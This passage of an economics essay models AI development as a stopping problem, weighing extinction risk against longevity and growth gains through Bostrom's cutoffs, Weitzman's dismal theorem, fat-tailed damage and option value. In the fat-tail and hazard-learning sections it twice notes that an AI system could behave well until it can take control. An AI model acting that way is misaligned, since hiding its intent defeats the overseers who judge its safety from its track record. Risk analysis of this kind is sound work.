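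Applying the three assumptions to Jones's case with less discounting, γ = 2 and infinite consumption gives very different cutoffs.

| Population if AI halves deaths | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Grows half a point a year faster forever | 91% |
| Doubles relative to the path without AI, then grows at the old rate | 42% |
| Stays on the path without AI because births fall | 3.1% |

The cutoff of 3.1 percent follows from adding up years of life regardless of whose they are, so that one life of 200 years counts the same as two lives of 100. It does not mean that people would gain nothing from living longer. Anyone who thinks that people alive today have a special claim not to die will reject adding up years in this way.

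### Counting only people alive today

Philosophers call Bostrom's choice to count only existing people a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, society either launches superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) immediately or never does. Launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life, if

risk of extinction < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. If quality of life stays the same, the formula gives his 97 percent cutoff. A higher quality of life raises the cutoff most when AI adds few years of life. If AI adds only 20 years, doubling the quality of life raises the cutoff from 33 to 67 percent.

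Bostrom then adds pure time preference, which adds ρ to both death rates. He also considers people who are risk-averse about how long they live. For them, the value of a life rises with its discounted length to the power 0.74, a mid-range estimate from health economics. His formulas imply these cutoffs for choosing between launching now and never launching.

| | No discounting | ρ of 3% |
|---|---|---|
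| Same quality of life | 97% | 44% |
| Same quality, averse to gambles | 93% | 35% |
| Life twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| Life twice as good, averse to gambles | 96% | 61% |

Discounting lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk because the gain comes late. At 3 percent, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years that people would risk are worth about 18. A high discount rate therefore makes Bostrom's decision-maker more cautious, although it made the planner who faces a lasting hazard less cautious.

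The effect of aversion to gambles looks small only because the assumed aversion is mild. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Under his middle estimate of this aversion, a person refuses that coin flip but accepts a 40 percent chance of immediate death for the same gain. Many people would presumably refuse that too. The estimates also come from research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for lives of a thousand years. If the value of life rose only with the logarithm of its length, the formula's limiting case, no gain could justify any risk of immediate death.

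### Moving fast, then pausing

Society can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk, but some people alive today will die before then. Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. The table shows the best delay in years if the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| ρ | Life equally good after launch | Life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 |
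| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 |

A higher discount rate ρ favors waiting if AI only lengthens life, because discounting removes most of the value of the extra centuries. If AI also makes life much better, a higher ρ favors launching earlier, because impatient people want the improvement soon. With life twice as good and a ρ of 3 percent, aversion to gambles lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 to 21 percent.

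Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In his scenarios the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. He adds that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

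These results are averages over people with very different interests. With ρ at 3 percent and no change in quality of life, the cutoff is 76 percent for someone with 10 years left to live and 34 percent for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favors an earlier launch.

The opposite follows if years of life beyond about 70 add little value. The old would then have little to gain, while the young could still lose most of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects this view because people may tire of old age only when it brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two thirds would trade no more than a month.

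### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

Critics object most strongly to leaving out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left the wider question for later, but Haggstrom does not accept this as an excuse, because policymakers may take the results as advice. In the comments on the paper, Bostrom tells readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one element of a more plausible position, and thinks it is worth working out separately what each element implies.

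The usual objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple can have a child now, whose life will be barely good, or wait and have a different child with a wonderful life. Having the first child makes nobody worse off, so a narrow person-affecting view permits it. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Elliott notes that a growing number of philosophers accept this verdict, while others have built wider versions of the view that avoid it, and then develops a new dilemma from the same problem. This matters for AI because any long delay changes who will be born, so nearly everyone who would live a century from now falls outside Bostrom's count.

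Existing people may also care about more than their own years of life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, mentions in the comments that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom answers that concern for children favors a later launch and concern for aging parents an earlier one, so the two roughly balance. His answer covers only relatives who are alive now, not a wish for humanity to continue, which he agrees would need a separate analysis.

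It is unclear how strong this wish is. Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey evidence. Another commenter cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That finding weakens the claim that people care a great deal about distant generations, but it does not show that they would gamble their own lives for a chance of living much longer.

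Haggstrom's objection about consent would apply even if the calculation were right. He argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Similarly, a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the odds are good. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from Kulveit that an analysis can inform a choice regardless of who should make it. That reply defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify launching without consent.

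Another objection starts from Bostrom's remark that his extinction probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter asks whether it would then be right to kill 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Bostrom's calculation treats this as no worse than a 97 percent risk of extinction, and anyone who cares about later generations should prefer it, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replies that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable, only to show that AI would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He adds that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery leaves people with very unequal outcomes.

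Other commenters question whether superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but points out that progress has been slow. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life to 80 years, his undiscounted cutoff would fall only from 97 to 94 percent. With a ρ of 3 percent, the cutoff would fall from 44 to 28 percent, or to 12 percent if ordinary medicine gave people 200 more years. A decision-maker who discounts at ordinary rates therefore needs a forecast of how medicine would progress without superintelligence.

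### Giving later generations some weight

A decision-maker can count the welfare of both people alive now and later generations. Suppose that, without superintelligence, humanity would last for T more years at its present size, and that superintelligence would add 1,360 years to the life of each person alive now but change nothing for those born later. Without discounting, the cutoff is then 1,360/(1,360 + T), which is 58 percent if T is 1,000 years, 12 percent if it is 10,000 and 1.3 percent if it is 100,000. If superintelligence also made every later life 5 percent better, the cutoff would stay above 4.7 percent however long humanity lasted, because that gain would last as long as the future at risk.

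Even a modest concern for future generations can delay the best launch date by years. One commenter on Bostrom's paper recalculated the version without discounting for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to protect later generations. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching after 8 months maximizes people's own life expectancy, at 1,120 more years. Waiting 11 years still gives them about 1,008 years and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to 6 percent.

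## Allowing for fat-tailed damage

So far the stopping rule has allowed for only one kind of disaster, the loss of everything. AI could also cause smaller ones, from a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity to a collapse that halves world output. To include them, a planner needs to know how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. The distribution of losses has a fat tail if the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows, and a thin tail otherwise.

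### How the tail exponent works

Let L now stand for the share of yearly consumption that a disaster destroys. Suppose every disaster costs at least 1 percent, and the chance that it costs more than L is

(0.01/L)^α

This is a power law, the standard example of a fat tail, and α is its tail exponent. Disasters ten times as large are ten times as rare at α = 1 and a hundred times as rare at α = 2. The last column of the table shows a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution with the same average loss as the α = 2 case, about 2 percent.

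| Loss greater than | α = 1 | α = 2 | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| Everything | 1% | 0.01% | about 1 in 10⁴³ |

The chance of losing everything is a hundred times higher at α = 1 than at α = 2, but the two are hard to tell apart from a short record of disasters. The probability that five disasters would all cause losses below 10 percent is 59 percent at α = 1 and 95 percent at α = 2. An estimate of α = 1.5 from ten disasters would have a standard error of about 0.5, so both values would still be plausible.

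A planner who thinks α = 1 and α = 2 are equally likely should average the probabilities of losing everything under each, not the exponents. That average is about 0.5 percent, five times the 0.1 percent that α = 1.5 would give. Not knowing the exponent therefore makes the tail fatter than it would be at the middle estimate.

Climate economists have the same problem. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The chance of at least 10°C is 4.1 percent with the fat tail and 0.7 percent with the thin one. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which is right.

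### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman derives a general result, which he calls the dismal theorem, from the way ignorance fattens tails. His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and an uncertain amount C later. He asks how much consumption people today would give up to guarantee one small extra unit in the later period. That amount is proportional to the expected marginal utility of the extra unit, which is the average of C^(−γ) over all possible futures.

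Let z = −ln C, so that each increase of 1 in z divides consumption by about 2.7. Marginal utility is then e^(γz), which grows exponentially with z. If z follows a normal distribution with a known variance, the probability of large values of z falls faster than marginal utility grows, so average marginal utility is finite.

But nobody knows the variance. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and a few of the variances that fit the data are very large. Averaging over all of them turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of z, roughly z^(−N). N rises with the amount of data and prior knowledge. Each possible future therefore contributes about

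e^(γz) · z^(−N)

to the average. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the total is infinite however large N is. More evidence only moves the point at which the contributions start to grow.

Taken literally, the result means that society should give up almost all its consumption to make the distant future slightly safer. Weitzman rejects that reading and concludes that economists can't safely cut off the tail of a distribution just because the events in it are improbable, and that how they treat extreme outcomes may matter more than the discount rate.

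### The assumption that makes the answer infinite

The fat tail gives an infinite answer only if marginal utility has no upper limit. If N is 20 and γ is 2, for example, the contributions shrink until z reaches 10 and then grow. At z = 10, consumption is 1/22,000 of today's level, or less than $2 a year for an average American. Everybody would have died well before consumption fell that far, so the infinite answer comes from levels too low for anyone to survive.

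Putting a finite value on survival removes the infinity. Weitzman does this by adding a floor on consumption below which people die, and setting the utility of death to zero. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + value of survival), where the value of survival is measured in years of consumption. The table shows what his formula implies for a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life.

| Value of survival | Floor, relative to today's consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid the risk |
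|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |

The first row matches Jones's calibration and applies to a sacrifice made every year from then on. The value of 100 is a rough estimate for one person's whole remaining life, so it suits a one-time sacrifice. Weitzman uses 1,000 to illustrate the possibility that civilisation is worth more than the sum of individual lives.

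He considers such a cap an incomplete solution, because it replaces infinity with a large number that depends on a value nobody knows. The last two rows support his view, since raising the value of survival from 100 to 1,000 turns a large sacrifice into an almost total one.

### Objections and replies

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) questions how often the theorem's conditions hold. He points out that the fat tail in Weitzman's model applies to the logarithm of consumption. If the tail applies to consumption itself, so that the chance of consumption falling below a low level c is proportional to c^a, expected marginal utility is infinite only when γ is high enough.

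Nordhaus estimated a from historical disasters, including falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values between about 2.3 and 4.5. He sets the threshold for γ at 1 + a. That is correct if a describes the probability density, but his estimates describe cumulative probabilities, for which the threshold is a. A γ of 2 is below both thresholds, though only narrowly below a at the lowest estimate. More seriously, national disasters may be a poor guide to a global one, because a country in collapse can still receive food and loans from abroad.

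Nordhaus also considers an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, society should pay no matter how small the chance of impact, even if it is one in 10^1,000,000. Nobody would accept spending that much at such odds. He adds that the theorem includes no policy, and that an enormous expected loss is not a reason to act if no available policy would reduce it. Likewise, the expected loss from AI, however large, does not justify a stopping rule that would not reduce it. Nordhaus (2011) concludes in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

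Pindyck shows that a thin tail can justify more spending on prevention than a fat one if marginal utility has a ceiling. In his example, consumption is 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming, and γ is 2. If marginal utility stops rising at 6°C, where consumption has fallen to a seventh, his formulas give an expected marginal utility of 11.2 with the thin tail and 9.0 with the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution gives the higher value because it makes warming of 2 to 4°C more likely. If marginal utility keeps rising until 15°C, the fat-tailed distribution gives the higher value, 17.0 compared with 13.0.

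Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, defends the theorem against some of these objections. He adds a policy that changes the odds of warming but cannot guarantee anyone a fixed amount of future consumption. Expected welfare can then be infinitely negative under every policy, so including policy does not always remove the problem. He finds only the objection to the utility function convincing. If utility is bounded, events that are improbable enough can't reverse the ranking of two policies.

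Choosing the bound is still an ethical decision. In one of Millner's examples, raising one parameter of a bounded utility function from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 10⁸. He also shows that if a tiny minority is extremely averse to risk, total welfare can be unbounded even when every individual's utility is bounded.

Millner adds that Weitzman's model leaves out the fall in population as consumption approaches zero, when fewer people are alive to experience the misery that makes marginal utility so high. He proposes adding up the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds a minimum level. The worst outcomes then usually have a finite weight, because they leave so few people alive.

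In reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) writes that he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Simon Dietz's *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) gives those ideas some support. It put fat-tailed inputs into a climate-economy model and found that welfare depends strongly on tail risks, but that the discount rate can still matter. The theorem therefore rules out ignoring an outcome merely because it is improbable, but it doesn't require a planner to spend without limit on safety.

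### Extinction and smaller disasters in the stopping rule

Both sides of this debate mention AI in passing, but neither models it. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement".

In the stopping rule, the most a planner can lose is V(F), the large but finite value of stopping at the current capability level. The planner needs to know the probability of extinction, and the tail exponent matters only because it affects that probability. If an increment has a 1 percent step hazard, the decision is the same whether that 1 percent comes from a fat tail or a thin one.

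For smaller disasters, the tail exponent sets the expected damage directly. A permanent loss of a tenth of all future welfare is a tenth as bad as extinction, so a 1 percent chance of it counts the same as a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. The planner can add up these losses, each multiplied by its probability. Let d be the expected share of future welfare lost to smaller disasters for each unit of capability added. The rule becomes

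u′/u = k + d + h′/(ρ + h)

Here d covers only damage from taking the step. If a system can also cause disasters in any year that people use it, the planner should multiply the yearly probability of each permanent loss by the share of welfare lost and add the results to h. For temporary losses, the planner should subtract the expected yearly damage from u.

Consumption losses must first be converted into welfare losses. With Jones's utility function at γ = 2, losing 10 percent of consumption removes less than 2 percent of welfare, losing half removes 17 percent, and losing six sevenths removes all of it. The example below therefore treats any larger loss as equivalent to extinction.

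Suppose an increment has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that reduces consumption by at least 1 percent, and that disaster sizes follow the power law above. The last column assumes that people recover fully from the smaller disasters after ten years, with a discount rate of 2 percent and no state hazard.

| Tail exponent | Cost from total losses, k | Cost from smaller losses, d, if permanent | Total | Total if people recover |
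|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | 0.21% | 0.45% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

An increment that raises welfare by 0.3 percent is easily worth taking at α = 2. At α = 1, it is not worth taking if the smaller losses are permanent, and only just worth taking if people recover. Total losses make up about half the expected harm at α = 1, but only 4 percent at α = 2 if the smaller losses are permanent. A planner who is confident that α is close to 2 should therefore worry mainly about disasters that people would survive.

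This calculation assumes that one power law covers everything from a minor accident to extinction. That is reasonable if large disasters are small ones that spread further, as with computer viruses or engineered diseases. It is a poor assumption for an AI system that behaves well until it can take control, because such a system would cause few small accidents beforehand. A record of minor incidents would then be of little use for estimating the chance of extinction. It is safer to estimate k separately and use the tail exponent only for d.

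### Several catastrophes at once

Catastrophe could come from sources other than AI, and a society that pays to avert one catastrophe has less left to spend on the others. Pindyck imagines twelve potential catastrophes, each worth 10 percent of GDP to avert if it were the only one. Spending that much on each would take 120 percent of GDP.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, work out how much society should give up to avert several disasters. In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a later date unless society pays to avert them. With γ = 2 and no discounting, society would give up to 40 percent of its consumption, both now and later, to avert either disaster alone. It would give up to 60 percent to avert both, rather than the sum of 80 percent, because each sacrifice makes people poorer and so makes the next one hurt more.

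Suppose averting either of two identical disasters costs 35 percent of consumption. Welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. Each disaster looks worth averting by itself, but the best policy is to avert one and accept the other.

For any number of disasters, let w be the share of consumption that society would give up to avert a given disaster, and τ the share that averting it costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

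B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

When γ is above 1, society should choose the set of disasters to avert that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of averting several disasters add together, but the costs multiply. In one example, averting a large disaster is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either of two smaller disasters is worth three eighths of consumption and costs a fifth.

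| Disasters averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

A government that dealt with the worst disaster first would miss the best choice. This problem disappears if utility is logarithmic, in which case society should avert every disaster for which the benefit of averting it exceeds the cost. The problem is also negligible if the projects to avert disasters are few and small relative to the economy.

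These disasters reduce consumption but leave people alive, so the results need some adjustment for extinction. In the two-disaster example, the second threat raises the share of consumption worth giving up to avert the first from 33 to 40 percent, because it would leave people poorer and make each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. An extinction risk does not have this effect. Suppose AI and a pandemic each have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. With Jones's utility function at γ = 2, people should be willing to give up 37.5 percent of consumption permanently to remove either risk, whether or not the other exists.

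Removing both risks is worth 53 percent of consumption, which is still less than the 75 percent found by adding the separate amounts. If society had already given up 30 percent to remove the AI risk, it should give up at most 28 percent of the remainder to remove the pandemic risk. Cheap measures such as testing models before release barely reduce what is left for pandemic defence, but giving up years of rapid growth could reduce it a great deal. A planner considering a long halt to AI should therefore compare whole packages of policies, including what each would leave for preventing pandemics and war.

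In Martin and Pindyck's model, halving the likelihood of a disaster is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. If elimination is worth 40 percent of consumption and γ is 2, halving the likelihood is worth 25 percent. Slowing AI or making it safer may therefore provide much of the benefit of stopping it, if doing so reduces the hazard by a similar proportion.

AI may also change the other risks. Martin and Pindyck allow for policies that affect several disasters at once, such as measures against nuclear terrorism that also make bioterrorism less likely. In the stopping rule, such effects belong in h′, which should include extinction risks from every source. Suppose the earlier increment, with its step hazard of 0.3 percent, helps people detect new diseases and so lowers the yearly extinction hazard by 0.01 percentage points instead of raising it. The capitalised change of 0.4 percent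 is then a gain that outweighs the step hazard even if living standards do not improve.

If the same increment also made it easier to design a lethal virus, the gain could shrink or turn into a loss. A model that can do one may well be able to do the other, so the planner needs to estimate the net effect.

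## Allowing for irreversibility and learning

The general stopping rule compares taking the next increment with stopping for good. A planner can usually also wait, learn more about the system and then decide. The rule leaves out the value of waiting, which arises because a planner who waits can still advance later, while extinction is irreversible.

### The value of keeping the choice open

Suppose staying at the current capability level is worth 100. The next increment is worth 110 if it is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous. Advancing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 110, or 104.5, so the planner should prefer advancing to stopping for good.

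Now suppose the planner could spend a year on tests that show for certain whether the system is dangerous. The delay costs 1 of the gain, so a safe system is then worth 109. If the tests find danger, the planner stays at 100. Waiting is therefore worth

0.95 × 109 + 0.05 × 100 = 108.55

which is better than advancing now. If the year of tests revealed nothing, the planner would end up taking the same gamble a year late, for 0.95 × 109, or 103.55, and advancing now would be better. The difference between 108.55 and 103.55 is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known. It is 5 because the tests have a 5 percent chance of saving the 100 that a dangerous system would destroy.

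A planner who is sure of getting an answer should accept a delay that costs up to 5.3, more than half of what a safe system would add. Real tests are less reliable. If they catch half of all dangerous systems and wrongly flag a tenth of safe ones, and the planner does not advance when a system is flagged, waiting is worth 105.2, slightly more than advancing now. If they wrongly flag a fifth of safe systems, waiting is worth 104.3 and the planner should advance now.

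The argument also depends on the harm being irreversible. If people could switch off a dangerous system and return to a world worth 99, advancing now would be worth 0.95 × 110 + 0.05 × 99, or 109.45. Trying the system would then be a better way to find out whether it is dangerous than waiting.

Two 1974 papers established this result independently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered activities that permanently damage the environment and concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict them somewhat. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarize the shared finding that a decision-maker should lean towards delay, even when waiting has drawbacks, if the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible and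 more information is coming. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. It doesn't require risk aversion, and the planner in the example has none beyond what the welfare figures already include.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

Delay also causes permanent losses, such as the death of a patient a year before a cure arrives. In the example, these losses are part of what the planner gives up by waiting, and if they exceed 5.3, the planner should advance without the answer.

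Spending on precautions can also be irreversible. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) studied this problem for pollution. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage turns out to be serious and permanent. But it may also want to spend less today on pollution control equipment, which would be wasted if the damage turned out to be small. These motives conflict, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether the society should control pollution more or less today.

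In climate models, the second motive can outweigh the first. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein published a general test for whether the prospect of better information should make people more cautious. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet the test's conditions, so the test is inconclusive there. In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also added learning to a numerical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less today if it expects to learn more about the damage.

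For AI, this case for waiting is stronger when the delay is easy to reverse. A company that postpones a training run for six months can use its chips to serve customers in the meantime, so it loses little that it can't get back. A government that dismantles data centers and lets research teams disperse can't recover what it gave up if the next system proves safe.

### When better information calls for less caution

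Even without sunk costs, expecting to learn more can be a reason to take more risk now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when this happens. In their two-period model, people consume a product that may be toxic. The harm depends on their total consumption, and they learn something about how bad it is between the two periods. The question is whether expecting better information should make them consume less in the first period.

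Better information has two effects. It lets people match their later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to save up safety now. But it also makes their future more variable, since they will react strongly to good or bad news, and people who want a buffer against an uncertain future will hold back today. The first effect grows with risk aversion, A, and the second with prudence, P, which measures how much people save when their future becomes riskier. For the utility functions used in the earlier sections, with consumption c,

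A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c

Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of better information leads to more caution now only if absolute prudence (P) is more than twice absolute risk aversion (A). If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, this condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the two effects cancel. With γ = 2, the prospect of better information should make people consume more of the suspect product now.

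An irreversibility constraint favours more caution. In Gollier and colleagues' numerical example with γ = 0.5, going from no information to the most informative signal they tried cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove what has already built up, consumption falls below 2. With γ = 2 and the same constraint, more information can lower consumption slightly or raise it, depending on how much information people already expect.

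Economists disagree about how much to rely on these conditions. Narain and colleagues argue that they are sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may hold even where Gollier and colleagues' conditions fail. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in standard models means a high γ. A later survey by Gollier and Treich, *Option Value and Precaution*, concludes that the precautionary prescription has "a weak economic basis" once effects other than irreversibility are considered.

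The original argument is stronger for a step that could cause extinction. In the example with the 110 and the 0, a planner who has advanced into a catastrophe has no later decision to improve, so better information raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of advancing unchanged, whatever γ is. Gollier and colleagues study harm that grows with use and that people can respond to once they understand it. Their result therefore matters more for deciding how widely to use AI systems that may do gradual damage, for instance to schooling or jobs.

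### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Tests may not show whether the hazard is high or low, and the planner then has to act without knowing. Suppose the hazard of running an AI system is either 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year, with equal odds. For a single year, only the average of 1 percent matters, but over longer periods, using the average gives the wrong answer.

| Years | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if the hazard were exactly 1% | Odds that the hazard is the lower one, given survival |
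|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 54% |
| 40 | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 53% | 37% | 86% |
| 200 | 42% | 14% | 97% |

Over 40 years, the chance of survival is 96 percent at the lower hazard and 47 percent at the higher one, which averages to 71 percent. At the mean hazard, it is 67 percent. The average is higher because people killed in one catastrophe can't be killed in a second, so the higher hazard does less extra damage in later years than a calculation using the mean hazard implies.

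The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The safe and dangerous cases started out equally likely, but a world that has lasted 40 years is about twice as likely to be safe as dangerous, because 96 percent of safe worlds last that long and only 47 percent of dangerous ones do. The expected hazard has therefore fallen from 1 to 0.69 percent a year, although the system itself is no safer than before.

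Learning from survival changes the stopping point in Jones's growth model, in some cases by a great deal. With logarithmic utility and growth of 10 percent a year, a planner who knew that the hazard was 1 percent a year would use the AI system for 40 years. A planner facing even odds of 0.1 and 1.9 percent should not stop at 40, because surviving that long lowers its estimate of the hazard enough to make more growth seem worth the risk. The formula gives about 940 years of use and an 80 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, learning extends use only from 4.5 years to 4.9, because the planner stops before survival has taught it much.

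In the bad half of cases, the planner with logarithmic utility learns that the hazard is high only when the catastrophe happens. A test that revealed the hazard before anyone switched the system on would be far better. If the test revealed a hazard of 1.9 percent a year, the planner would never start, because 10 percent growth isn't worth that danger. The overall chance of extinction would fall from 80 to about 30 percent.

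### Why a clean record says little about the next step

In that example, the planner learned something from survival because the same system ran for decades at the same hazard. Survival gives much weaker evidence during scaling. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes step hazard as the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so each new system starts without a track record of its own.

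Suppose every increment carries the same hazard, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent. After five increments without a catastrophe, the probability that the hazard is the lower one has risen from 50 to 52 percent. It would take about 127 catastrophe-free increments to make the lower hazard ten times as likely as the higher one.

Even this slow learning depends on all increments having the same hazard. If each new system has its own hazard, unrelated to the last, surviving the first five gives no information about the sixth. If the hazard rises with capability, people would see no catastrophe at low levels whether or not higher levels are deadly. And if the danger lies at a fixed but unknown threshold, as in Tsur and Zemel's model, each safe step can make the next one riskier.

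We can learn about a hazard faster from its smaller failures. If a hazard caused ten recoverable incidents for every catastrophe, five years without an incident would be as informative as 50 years without a catastrophe. As with fat-tailed damage, though, a record of small incidents doesn't help with a system that behaves well until it can take control.

### Learning as time passes

Economists have modeled how fast to adopt a new technology while people are still learning whether it is harmful. Their recommendations differ mainly because they assume the evidence comes from different sources.

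*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that learning comes with time. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has probability μ of leading to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at rate λ. Each sector using the new technology then tries to switch back, but with probability η it can't. The damage in the sectors that can't switch back is proportional to how capable the new technology has become.

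As long as no disaster arrives, the planner becomes more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ)

A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster. The planner should therefore start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as μ falls.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent, the disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. Yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The table shows what their formula implies if the new technology improves by 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year.

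| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth, because the damage grows along with the capability and lasts forever. At a 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss has a present value of 71 times the first year's loss if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few decades loses relatively little.

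The result reverses when a sector's harm is less than the output it gets from the new technology, so that faster growth calls for faster adoption. The estimates of 40 and 60 years also depend on numbers that Acemoglu and Lensman picked to illustrate the model. They got the 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. With a starting value of 5 percent instead, full adoption would take about 24 years at the slower growth rate.

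The assumption about learning is optimistic because the disaster arrives on the same schedule however many sectors have adopted the technology. A planner who has adopted nothing still learns whether it is dangerous, without suffering any harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks. But people can't learn the dangers of an AI system this way if nobody has built it, and society could not switch the remaining sectors back after human extinction.

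### Learning by using the technology

Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, starts from the opposite assumption, that some harms appear only when people use a technology on a large scale, so caution can leave society ignorant of them. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share adopted.

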